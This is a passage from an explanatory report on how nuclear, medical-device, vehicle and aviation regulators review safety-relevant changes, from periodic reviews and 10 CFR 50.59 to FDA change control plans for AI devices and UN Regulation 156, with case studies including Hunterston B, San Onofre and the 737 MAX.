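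The next review confirmed this. Using data up to mid-2014, EDF predicted that keyway cracking would begin in 2019. Its inspections found such cracking in the main population of bricks at Hunterston's Reactor 3 in October 2015. They had already found one keyway crack in Reactor 4 in August 2014, in an unusual type of brick that shrinks more than the others.

ONR therefore knew the forecast was wrong when it announced its decision in February 2017. It still judged the review adequate and accepted EDF's case for running the reactors until their planned closure in 2023, as long as inspections continued to support that case. World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy graphite review gets regulatory guidance* reports that EDF had added a separate way to shut the reactors down, so that they could operate safely with cracks. ONR also told EDF to define how much distortion would mark the end of a reactor's life,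 and to develop better equipment for inspecting the control rod channels.

In March 2018, an inspection of Reactor 3 at Hunterston B found more cracked bricks than EDF's operating allowance of 350. The safety case had shown that the core could tolerate 700. According to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), EDF's predictions had been too low because they left out the possibility that a crack in one brick could crack its neighbours. EDF's *Hunterston B Update* (2018) described the rate of cracking as "slightly higher" than modelled. EDF kept the reactor shut while it revised the case, and NucNet reports that it spent more than £125 million investigating the core.

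ONR agreed in August 2020 that Reactor 3 could run for about six more months. By then, EDF had raised the number of cracked bricks that it considered tolerable from 700 to 1,331. It predicted up to 781 after the six months, more than the old safety case would have allowed. ONR had technical reasons to accept the higher limit. A brick with a single crack less than 6 millimetres wide behaves almost like an intact one, and far fewer bricks had worse damage. The new analysis also showed that EDF's earlier earthquake model had not properly captured the rocking of the building, and that some of the keys between bricks could be up to 45% weaker than EDF had assumed. ONR agreed to the restart only after EDF had allowed for both problems.

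In April 2021, ONR agreed that both Hunterston reactors could run for a final six months or so, subject to inspections then under way. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) records that EDF committed to start removing the fuel by 7 January 2022, which was earlier than the closure date in the review.

The periodic review led to demands for limits on distortion and better inspection equipment. Inspections found the cracks, first in 2014 and 2015 and then in larger numbers in 2018. If EDF had relied on the ten-year cycle alone, it might not have corrected its forecast until the next review, due around 2027. By then, the reactors would have reached their planned closure date.

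### Forty-year-old reactors in France

France has carried out periodic reviews on a much larger scale. EDF has 32 reactors there of similar design, each of about 900 megawatts, and their fourth reviews determine whether they can run beyond 40 years. EDF and the French regulator first worked on the questions common to all 32, starting in 2013 and ending with a regulatory decision in February 2021. Each reactor also has its own review, and the programme runs into the 2030s.

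The regulator set an unusually ambitious benchmark when it asked EDF to bring the old reactors as close as practicable to the safety objectives for its new reactor at Flamanville. One result is a system to spread out and cool molten fuel if it escapes from the reactor vessel. Engineers in the 1970s did not include such a system, and EDF would have had no reason to add it under a rule that applied only to changes.

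Tricastin 1, the first of the 32, had its ten-yearly shutdown of about six months in 2019. The regulator gave its final decision on continued operation in August 2023. EDF makes many of the improvements during the shutdown and the rest over the following years.

The cost of the reviews is harder to determine. In 2020, EDF estimated that its French refurbishment programme would cost €49.4 billion from 2014 to 2025. That total covers the whole fleet and includes replacing worn-out equipment and other maintenance that EDF would have needed anyway, so it is far more than the cost of the reviews. Most of the expense comes from work on the plants, and paperwork accounts for only a small part.

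The IAEA supports joint reviews of reactors of the same design because they save effort, but only for subjects on which the reactors are alike. The condition of the equipment, for example, needs a separate check at each reactor because it may have corroded differently.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami roughly 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about six metres. The water flooded most of the emergency generators and electrical switchgear. The cooling failed, and three reactor cores melted.

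The Japanese government asked nuclear operators to carry out periodic safety reviews from 1992 and made them a legal duty in 2003. The reviews concentrated on how companies ran and maintained their plants, and did not oblige TEPCO to reassess the tsunami hazard from scratch. That reassessment was part of a separate exercise, in which the regulator asked operators to check their existing plants against new earthquake guidelines, issued in 2006, that also covered tsunamis. TEPCO had not finished this check by March 2011.

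However, TEPCO already had a warning from a 2008 trial calculation by its engineers, which gave a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. The company asked for further study and did not build higher defences.

A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cut off all power. It also called for a law applying new safety standards to existing reactors, and Japan has since passed one. In its 2015 report on the accident, the IAEA found that Japanese rules had fallen short of international practice in areas including periodic reviews and the reassessment of hazards.

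Fukushima is therefore poor evidence against the kind of review the IAEA recommends, which includes hazards as one of its 14 factors. Such a review might still not have saved the plant. It would probably have brought the 2008 calculation to the regulator's attention, but someone would then have had to order TEPCO to act and hold it to a deadline. The unfinished work at Sizewell B shows that gaps can stay open for ten years even when the review is published and the regulator is active.

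The UK government's *UK sixth National Report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* credits periodic reviews with many years of safety improvements at British plants. After Fukushima, Britain concluded that it needed no significant corrective action to meet its obligations under the convention. However, the government was assessing its own system, and no British plant has faced a test comparable to Fukushima.

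### The American alternative

The United States does not require ten-yearly reviews. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at each plant and increases oversight when performance declines. It also assesses significant events and new research as they arise.

A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the operator can then apply to renew it for 20 years at a time. For a renewal, the NRC concentrates on how the operator will manage ageing, particularly in structures and long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel. It does not reassess the whole design against current standards.

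A separate rule limits the NRC's power to backfit, the American term for imposing new requirements on existing plants. In general, the NRC must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It does not have to show this if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to make a plant comply with existing rules.

According to *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*, by EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, the NRC has concluded that this system already meets the aims of periodic review. Those aims include finding parts that could limit a plant's life and comparing the plant with modern standards to see where improvements would be worth their cost. The IAEA accepts in its draft guide that a continuous programme can achieve the same results if it has enough scope, frequency, depth and rigour, and adds that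 such a programme may avoid a large backlog of improvements arriving at once.

Defenders of the American system can also point to its speed. In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, the NRC ordered every American nuclear power plant to prepare to keep its reactors cool through a long loss of power. It did not have to wait for each plant's turn in a ten-year cycle. The backfit rule also gives companies some assurance that they will not have to rebuild a plant every time engineers improve on its design.

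The US system is weakest at comparing old reactors with modern standards. An old reactor can comply fully with its licence yet lack protections that the NRC would require in a new one. Nobody has to list all these differences on a fixed schedule, so some may go unexamined until an accident draws attention to them.

The NRC's own task force on Fukushima described the existing requirements as a "patchwork" in July 2011. It recommended that operators reconfirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years, which would have introduced a periodic review for the kind of hazard that destroyed the Japanese plant. The NRC eventually decided against such a rule. Instead, its staff now continuously collect and assess new information on natural hazards. They can respond sooner than a ten-yearly review would allow, provided they recognise which new findings matter and for which plants.

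## How do nuclear operators decide which plant changes need approval first?

A British nuclear operator grades every modification by the harm it could cause if designed or carried out badly, and the grade determines who must review it. An American operator tests a change against eight criteria and must obtain a licence amendment if the change meets any of them. In both countries the operator makes the first decision, as an offshore company does when it judges whether a change is material.

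### The British grades

Licence Condition 22, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires the licensee to control any modification that may affect safety and to classify it by its safety significance. A modification is any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs and replacements. Replacing a valve with an identical one therefore counts, as does a change to the safety case alone, such as the higher limit on cracked bricks at Hunterston B.

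Each licensee writes its own grading scheme. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors reissued in April 2026, describes four grades a scheme may contain.

| Grade | What the modification could do if badly designed or carried out | ONR's usual role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | Substantially increase radiological risk, with a significant hazard off the site, or significantly alter the safety argument | Approves it in advance |
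| 2 or B | Cause a significant but less serious hazard, mainly on the site, while the principles behind the safety argument stay the same | Receives information about it |
| 3 or C | Cause a minor hazard inside a building | None |
| 4 or D | At most, cause a hazard in the immediate work area | None |

ONR gives a dose above 5 millisieverts as an example of a significant off-site hazard. The average person in Britain receives roughly 5 millisieverts from all sources in two years.

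Changes in the higher grades also get more scrutiny inside the company. ONR's *LC 14* says these changes may need an independent assessment by people who neither wrote the safety case nor run the plant. The case should then go to the company's nuclear safety committee, which must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the company's operation. The committee only advises, but the company must tell ONR if it intends to reject the advice. ONR can also set hold points between the stages of a large modification, which the company may not pass without ONR's written consent.

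Inspectors expect a company to grade a change by its unmitigated consequence, meaning what could happen if no safety system worked and nobody intervened. Suppose a company wants to alter the system that cools its used fuel, and it has a backup system and engineers who are confident in the design. It should still grade the work as if it went badly and the backup failed. Otherwise it could use its confidence in the design to avoid the review meant to test that confidence. ONR accepts limited exceptions at existing plants, where the work clearly doesn't affect a proven safety system.

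### When the grade is too low

A company that grades a modification too low can skip the independent assessment and the committee, and ONR may never hear about the work. Inspectors check the grades of a sample of open modifications, and ONR can order the company to halt a modification and not resume it without ONR's consent. But a sample can easily miss a wrong grade, so catching one depends heavily on whether someone inside the company is willing to object. ONR warns that inadequate internal challenge has contributed to major accidents.

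A company could also get lower grades by splitting one large modification into several small ones. Inspectors check that it has not done this without good reason, and may expect a "master" proposal that covers all the stages. They also check the combined effect of separate modifications, so the company must keep a register of every current and planned modification.

The register is useful only if it is accurate. ONR tells inspectors to count the modifications that the company has finished but not formally closed. If there are many, drawings, training or operating instructions may no longer match the plant. The same controls apply to temporary modifications and to safety-related software, for which inspectors also look at how the company tests each change.

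### The American sequence

The American rule is section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). The NRC set the present criteria in a final rule (Federal Register, 1999). Under these criteria, the operator compares a proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyses possible accidents. This report serves many of the same purposes as a British safety case.

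Under the text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator goes through four steps.

1. It checks whether a more specific rule governs the change, and whether the change would alter the plant's technical specifications, which are operating limits in the licence. Any alteration to those limits needs an amendment, whatever the eight criteria would say.
2. It screens the change. This means deciding whether the change would affect a function described in the report, the way people perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that it works. If not, the operator can go ahead.
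3. If the change might do any of these things, the operator evaluates it against the eight criteria and writes down its reasons.
4. If the change meets even one criterion, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making it. It can also redesign the change or drop it.

Routine maintenance normally falls outside this sequence, so replacing a valve with an identical one, which counts as a modification in Britain, would need no evaluation in the United States. Operators have some incentive to define maintenance broadly. When the NRC addressed comments on draft guidance for the rule, it had the text clarified so that connecting new equipment to a safety-related power supply or adopting a new fuel design would not count as maintenance.

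### Two changes and eight criteria

Suppose the operator of an American nuclear plant wants to make two changes. The first replaces an emergency cooling valve with a model that opens in 12 seconds, instead of the ten given in the safety analysis report. The second replaces the electronics that shut the reactor down in an emergency. The old system has four separate channels of simple circuits, while the new one has four channels that all run the same software.

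Both changes affect functions in the report, so neither passes the screening step. The table gives all eight criteria in plain words, with likely answers.

| Would the change... | Slower valve | Shared software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent? | No, because the valve opens only after an accident has begun | No, if false alarms are no more common |
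| 2. make safety equipment more than minimally likelier to malfunction? | No, if tests show that it is as reliable as the old one | Unclear without good evidence about the software |
| 3. increase the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally? | No, because the calculated dose rises only from 50 to 52 millisieverts | No, if the reactor shuts down as quickly |
| 4. increase the consequences of a malfunction in the report more than minimally? | No, because a second valve still backs it up | No, if only one channel fails |
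| 5. make a different type of accident possible? | No | Probably not |
| 6. make possible a malfunction of safety equipment with a different result? | No, because it still fails in the closed position | Yes, because one software fault could disable all four channels |
| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | No, because the fuel casing stays below its temperature limit | No, if the reactor shuts down as quickly |
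| 8. depart from the report's method of analysis? | No, because engineers reran the same calculation | No, if the method stays the same |

The operator can install the valve without prior approval and keep the written evaluation on file. It needs a license amendment for the software because of criterion 6 alone, even if the new system is more reliable than the old one in ordinary operation. The old analysis was based on the channels failing separately, and the NRC has not yet considered a plant in which they could fail together.

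Under Criterion 8, an operator may alter part of an approved method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or may switch to another method that the NRC has approved for that use.

### What "minimal" means

Four of the criteria depend on the phrase "more than a minimal increase". For the two about frequency and likelihood, engineers may use their judgement. Industry guidance, which the NRC endorsed in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), also gives some numerical limits. If the operator can calculate the effect, an increase of up to 10% in the frequency of an accident counts as minimal, as does up to a doubling of the likelihood that a component malfunctions.

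An increase in consequences, which in practice means radiation dose, is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the existing calculated dose and the regulatory limit. In the slower valve's case, the calculated dose before the change is 50 millisieverts and the limit is 250, so the gap is 200 and the dose may rise by up to 20. The slower valve adds 2, so the increase is minimal.

The allowance applies to each change separately and is recalculated from the dose after earlier changes. This is because, under the rule, the safety analysis report includes changes that the operator has already evaluated, even if it has not yet published the updated version. If one change adds the full 20 millisieverts, the next may add 10% of the remaining 180, which is 18. After seven such changes the dose would be about 154, and the operator would have used more than half of the original gap without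 an amendment. The dose can never reach 250 this way, and for some accidents a lower guideline value would stop the increases sooner.

The NRC's own advisory committee questioned the 10% figure, and the arithmetic supports its criticism. The committee wrote that the rationale "lacks sufficient justification", although the NRC staff and the industry agreed on the figure. It also wanted a better explanation of how to manage incremental changes.

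### How many changes need approval?

There seems to be no public count of how many changes American operators screen out, evaluate and submit for licence amendment, at one plant or across the country. The rule's reporting requirements partly explain this. At least every 24 months, an operator must send the NRC a brief description of the changes it made under the rule and a summary of each evaluation. Researchers could count the evaluations from these reports, but screened-out changes generally do not appear in them. The operator must keep records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends, but those records stay with the operator.

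This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to copy the system. If 1% of changes needed an amendment, the threshold might be sensible, or operators might be answering the eight questions too leniently. Nobody can tell which without knowing the totals and independently checking a sample.

### San Onofre

The best-known dispute over the American rule concerns the San Onofre plant in Southern California, whose owners replaced the steam generators of both working reactors in 2009 and 2010. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them to make steam for the turbine. The tube walls are therefore a barrier against a radioactive release.

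Southern California Edison, the majority owner and operator, treated the job as a like-for-like replacement. According to Utility Dive, it installed the generators under 10 CFR 50.59 and so avoided the closer examination that comes with a licence amendment. But the new generators, made by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, each had several hundred more tubes than the old ones, a different tube alloy and a different arrangement of supports.

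On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked and the operators shut the reactor down. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling. The release was small, but it led to the discovery of unusual damage to hundreds of tubes in steam generators that KPBS, the San Diego public broadcaster, called "virtually new". The NRC calculated that the damage had developed after the equivalent of about 1.7 years at full power in Unit 2 and only one year in Unit 3. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison retired the plant in June 2013 after a long argument over whether a restart would be safe.

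NRC investigators traced the worst damage to Mitsubishi's computer modelling, which had underestimated how fast the steam would flow among the tubes. The flow made some tubes vibrate and rub against one another until their walls wore thin.

The NRC's independent Inspector General then examined how Edison had replaced the steam generators without a licence amendment. The inquiry followed questions from Congress and public interest groups, and its report, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2014), criticised both the NRC and Edison. KPBS reports that NRC inspectors looked at the replacement in 2009, before the new generators went into service, but failed to recognise "shortcomings" in Edison's evaluation. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* describes this as a missed opportunity to note the design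 changes.

The NRC staff addressed the Inspector General's criticisms in their own review of the agency's response. That review covered eight topics and produced 17 actions, which the NRC (2015) described as enhancements to processes that were already effective. That description is too favorable, because the inspection had missed the faults in Edison's evaluation.

### A wrong classification or a wrong design?

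If Edison put the change in the wrong category, that was a different mistake from the one that made the tubes fail.

An operator misclassifies a change if it concludes that the change meets none of the eight criteria when it meets at least one. There is some evidence of this at San Onofre, where an NRC inspection team in 2012 questioned whether Edison had properly considered criterion 8 when it switched computer programs for some structural calculations. Under that criterion, an operator that departs from an approved method in a way the rule does not allow needs an amendment, even if the new equipment works perfectly.

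The vibration resulted from a design error, because Mitsubishi's model wrongly predicted acceptable conditions among the tubes. An engineer who trusted that prediction would answer "no" when asked whether the new generators were more likely to malfunction, and could give that wrong answer while following the procedure correctly. A classification rule depends on the same analysis as the design, so an error in the analysis can make a dangerous change look minor.

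An amendment review might have found the error, a former senior NRC official told the Inspector General, according to Utility Dive. NRC specialists would have had a reason to ask why the supports had changed and how Mitsubishi had calculated the vibration. But the official was speaking with hindsight. Reviewers often check a company's calculations without repeating them, and both Mitsubishi and Edison had already missed the problem. If the amendment had concerned only the structural programs, the reviewers might never have studied the flow of steam. The misclassification, if there was one, probably deprived the NRC of a chance to find the error, but it is hard to say how good that chance was.

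The two mistakes also need different remedies. An outside check on a sample of evaluations can expose a wrong classification. An independent calculation, a realistic test or close monitoring of the running equipment is more likely to reveal a design error. The NRC separately found that Edison had failed to verify the generators' design adequately, which Edison had to do with or without an amendment. A leak and the inspections that followed revealed the damage.

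The British approach would probably have put the steam generators in the highest grade, because a serious tube failure with no working safety systems could release radioactivity beyond the site. The designer's prediction of little vibration would not have affected the grade. ONR could then have examined the design, although its specialists could have missed the error too. The drawback of this caution is that many sound modifications also go through a full review.

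### The proposed American changes

The NRC now wants to let operators make more changes without a license amendment. In July 2026 it published *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of proposals that follows a presidential order to revise its regulations. Two of the proposals concern 10 CFR 50.59.

One would allow an operator to use a probabilistic risk model to show that a change meets neither criterion 1 nor criterion 2. Such a model estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large early release would follow. The NRC must already have accepted the model for another purpose, and the change must preserve safety margins and the plant's independent layers of protection. Operators could still rely on engineering judgement. For some new types of reactor, whose licences depend more heavily on risk models from the start, the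 NRC had already accepted an alternative to the eight criteria in June (Federal Register, 2026).

The other proposal would relax criterion 8. An operator could adopt a new method of analysis without an amendment if the method passed tests under the operator's NRC-approved programme. The NRC would review the testing process and would no longer have to review each method. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that operators can currently need an amendment simply because a better tool differs from the one in their safety analysis report. The NRC expects new reactor designs to benefit most, because their operators will need to update their methods as they collect data.

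In August, the NRC estimated that the final rule would appear in December 2026 (*Executive Order 14300*, 2026). It had asked for comments on whether the risk proposal would work for digital systems. In late October, the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the order, on a different subject, the licensing of reactor designs (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

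San Onofre is a reason to be careful with the proposal on methods, because the worst damage there began with a model whose results looked acceptable. A good testing programme might have exposed the error by comparing the model with measurements from similar tubes in fast-flowing steam. If nobody had such measurements, the model could still have passed. The NRC has partly allowed for this by proposing to approve a separate testing process for each method of analysis, because it thinks a single process could not cover such different reactors and calculations.

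## How do regulators treat products whose software changes many times a year?

Regulators of medical devices and cars do not approve every software update separately. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a maker's plan for future changes to an AI-enabled medical device when it first authorises the device. Under UN Regulation 156, an authority certifies a carmaker's process for handling updates, and the carmaker returns for approval only if an update affects an approved feature. In both systems, the company is the first to decide whether an update needs approval, as American nuclear operators are under 10 CFR 50.59.

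### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

A company that sells a medical device in the United States must normally make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model on data from new patients can be such a change, so a company that wanted to retrain every few months could spend much of its time waiting for the FDA's review.

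In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of a medical device describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and once it has authorised both, the maker can make those changes without another submission. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has the same three components as the December 2024 version.

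The FDA illustrates them with an imaginary monitor for intensive care units. The software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Its plan would contain:

- **A description of modifications.** This lists each planned change, in this case retraining on more data. It also gives the expected frequency of updates, and says whether they install automatically and whether every hospital gets the same version.
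- **A modification protocol.** This covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing an update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals.
- **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests deal with the risks. For the monitor, the main risk is that a model with fewer false alarms also misses more real emergencies.

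The FDA leaves the pass marks in this example blank. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of unstable patients, and the plan allows a retrained version to fall at most two percentage points below that. The retrained version produces significantly fewer false alarms and detects 89% of unstable patients, in a test large enough to rule out a fall of more than two points. The maker can then release the update, revise the labelling, tell users and file the results.

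Each new version is compared with the original monitor, which prevents the slow drift that the American nuclear rule allows. If each version only had to come within two percentage points of the previous one, the detection rate could fall from 90% to 80% over five updates that all passed. The FDA doesn't require this safeguard in every plan, but it does ask makers how they will compare a new version with earlier ones, including the original.

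A maker that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device. But the FDA does not intend to re-examine changes made under a plan when the maker next submits the device, and asks only for a summary of them. If the pass marks were badly chosen, the maker could release several updates that meet them before the FDA noticed the problem.

One device with such a plan is Fibresolve, AI software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the plan along with the original device, and the maker has since used it to update the software. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients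 without the disease whom it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. Before release, the maker also had to check that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular subgroups of patients.

### Changes a plan cannot cover

By law, the changes in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a plan to "improve the model" would be too vague. The FDA illustrates these limits with hypothetical examples.

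| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps detection within the agreed margin | A claim that the monitor can predict instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for primary care staff | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
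| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The monitor is the most interesting of these for AI developers. In the FDA's example, the maker retrains the monitor to improve sensitivity and discovers that it can now also predict instability, which nobody had planned. The maker can't advertise the new ability under the old plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

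The ventilator software fails instead because the FDA had agreed to the retraining only with a particular test, which the maker could not carry out. Changing the plan itself will also generally require a new submission. A plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The FDA will consider plans for updates that install automatically, but suggests that makers firmly limit what those updates can change.

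### How many makers use the plans?

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they called this a "missed opportunity" and suspected barriers that nobody has yet identified. Some makers may simply not intend to retrain their models.

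*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts are right, there were only 15 plans in 2023 and 2025 combined. That is possible but would be odd, so the two studies probably identified devices or plans differently, though in both most devices had no plan.

Dabek's team also checked whether public documents for each plan reported a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. They found all four for 72% of the plans. The rest may be complete in the FDA's files, because makers can keep trade secrets out of public documents. The study checked only whether each element was reported, so a protocol could count as present even if it had a weak test or a lenient pass mark.

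Other regulators are taking up the idea. An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

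### Certifying a carmaker's update process

Carmakers have more trouble listing their updates in advance, because they may send new software to a car throughout its life. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained that manufacturers wanted to add new functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already on the road. This creates a problem for type approval, in which an authority approves a design and the manufacturer builds every car to match it. An update could change a car so that it no longer matches the approved design.

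UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) regulates vehicle software updates through the manufacturer's procedures. The authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must then identify the target vehicles and check that the software is compatible with them. It must also record whether the update affects any approved system, adds a function that was absent at approval, or otherwise affects the vehicle's safe operation. If the existing approval no longer covers the updated vehicle, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval.

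Suppose a carmaker prepares two updates in the same month. The first fixes a fault in the music player, and the maker records its checks and releases the update. The second changes how strongly the lane-keeping system turns the wheel. Steering is covered by UN Regulation No. 79, so the maker must work out whether the change alters anything the authority relied on when it approved the steering. If it does, the maker must go back to the authority before releasing the update.

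A software identification number, the RXSWIN, links a car's software to its approval. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of a steering system, whose number begins with "RX79", for the steering regulation, and continues with the maker's own code for the software. An inspector can read the number from the car and check whether the authority has approved that software. UL Solutions recommends a different number for each software version, but the Regulation requires a new one only when a change leads to a new or extended approval.

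The number is therefore only as reliable as the maker's judgement. If engineers wrongly decide that an update does not affect the steering approval, they have no reason to change the number or contact the authority, and the car will still appear to be approved. The authority can inspect the maker's records, but it may not discover the mistake until something goes wrong on the road.

The FDA examines the tests and pass marks for particular changes, whereas the vehicle authority mainly examines how the company makes decisions. The car system can therefore accommodate an update that nobody foresaw, but the authority knows less about each update before it reaches drivers. The Regulation partly compensates by requiring that a car can return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if an update fails during installation. This requirement does not help when an update installs correctly but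 makes the car steer badly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A safety assessment can become outdated before a product goes on sale if the design changes during development, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing greatly increased the power of one flight-control function, and key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know.

The function was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. It automatically pushed the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only if the plane met the air at a steep angle and the g-force was also high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. A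 single faulty angle sensor could now set off MCAS repeatedly.

This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports.

Boeing reassessed the more powerful version itself. It kept the hazard rating at "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests left out the faulty sensor reading that could cause such an activation. Pilots in the tests therefore did not face the confusing combination of alerts that the airline crews later faced.

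Boeing also had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and described the situation as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld the simulator result from the FAA, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

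The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA that described the 2016 MCAS change in detail. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. In the same month as the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. They agreed, and many pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

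Some people at the FAA therefore knew that MCAS had changed, but the people who needed to reconsider its safety did not. A rule that only required Boeing to "inform the FAA" might not have solved this. The notice has to reach whoever accepted the earlier assessment and show clearly what has changed, as the marked-up revisions submitted by British offshore operators do. The FAA had also authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, which the House committee criticised as a conflict of interest.

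Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Inspector General's findings on notification support it. Whether proper notification would have prevented the crashes is less certain. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its technical staff had known all the details. Even then, the staff could have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose the details of systems that can control a plane without a pilot's command.

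### When can a regulator approve a change in advance?

A regulator can approve future changes to a product if its purpose is bounded. Fibresolve will still help diagnose the same disease after its next update, so the FDA can decide now what would make that update satisfactory. The skin-lesion software loses this advantage once the maker offers it to patients, who may not recognise a poor photograph or a wrong answer. Regulation 156 requires regulators to predict less about the updates, but it still depends on a clear list of approved features.

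The regulator and the maker must also know what to measure and what result is good enough. Sensitivity and specificity are well-established measures for a diagnostic device, and for many diseases doctors have another way to confirm who is ill. It is much harder to set a pass mark for "gives good medical advice". A maker could measure something easier instead, but then an update might pass even though it made the advice worse.

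Finally, the test must predict how the product will behave in use, so the FDA wants test data from hospitals that did not supply the training data. For MCAS, Boeing had a bounded function and a measure of pilots' reactions, but its simulator tests left out the sensor fault. If the FAA had approved future versions based on those tests, the dangerous version could have passed.

Generative AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) contrasts older software, which has bounded inputs and predictable outputs, with tools that accept almost any question and may answer similar questions differently. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency would evaluate the finished medical product, not the general-purpose model inside it, so the test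 would at least cover a defined use. The paper proposes ten kinds of benchmark, including tests of whether a device recognises emergencies and stays within its intended scope when a user tries to push it beyond that scope. After a change, the maker could repeat the benchmarks that the original version passed.

The FDA also asks in its discussion paper whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports this trade. The consultancy argues that a study before launch measures only one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but only after patients have been exposed to those failures. The trade makes most sense where errors are easy to spot and do little harm before the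 maker can withdraw the update. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, and its clients would save money if the FDA asked for less evidence before launch. The FDA stresses that the discussion paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy.

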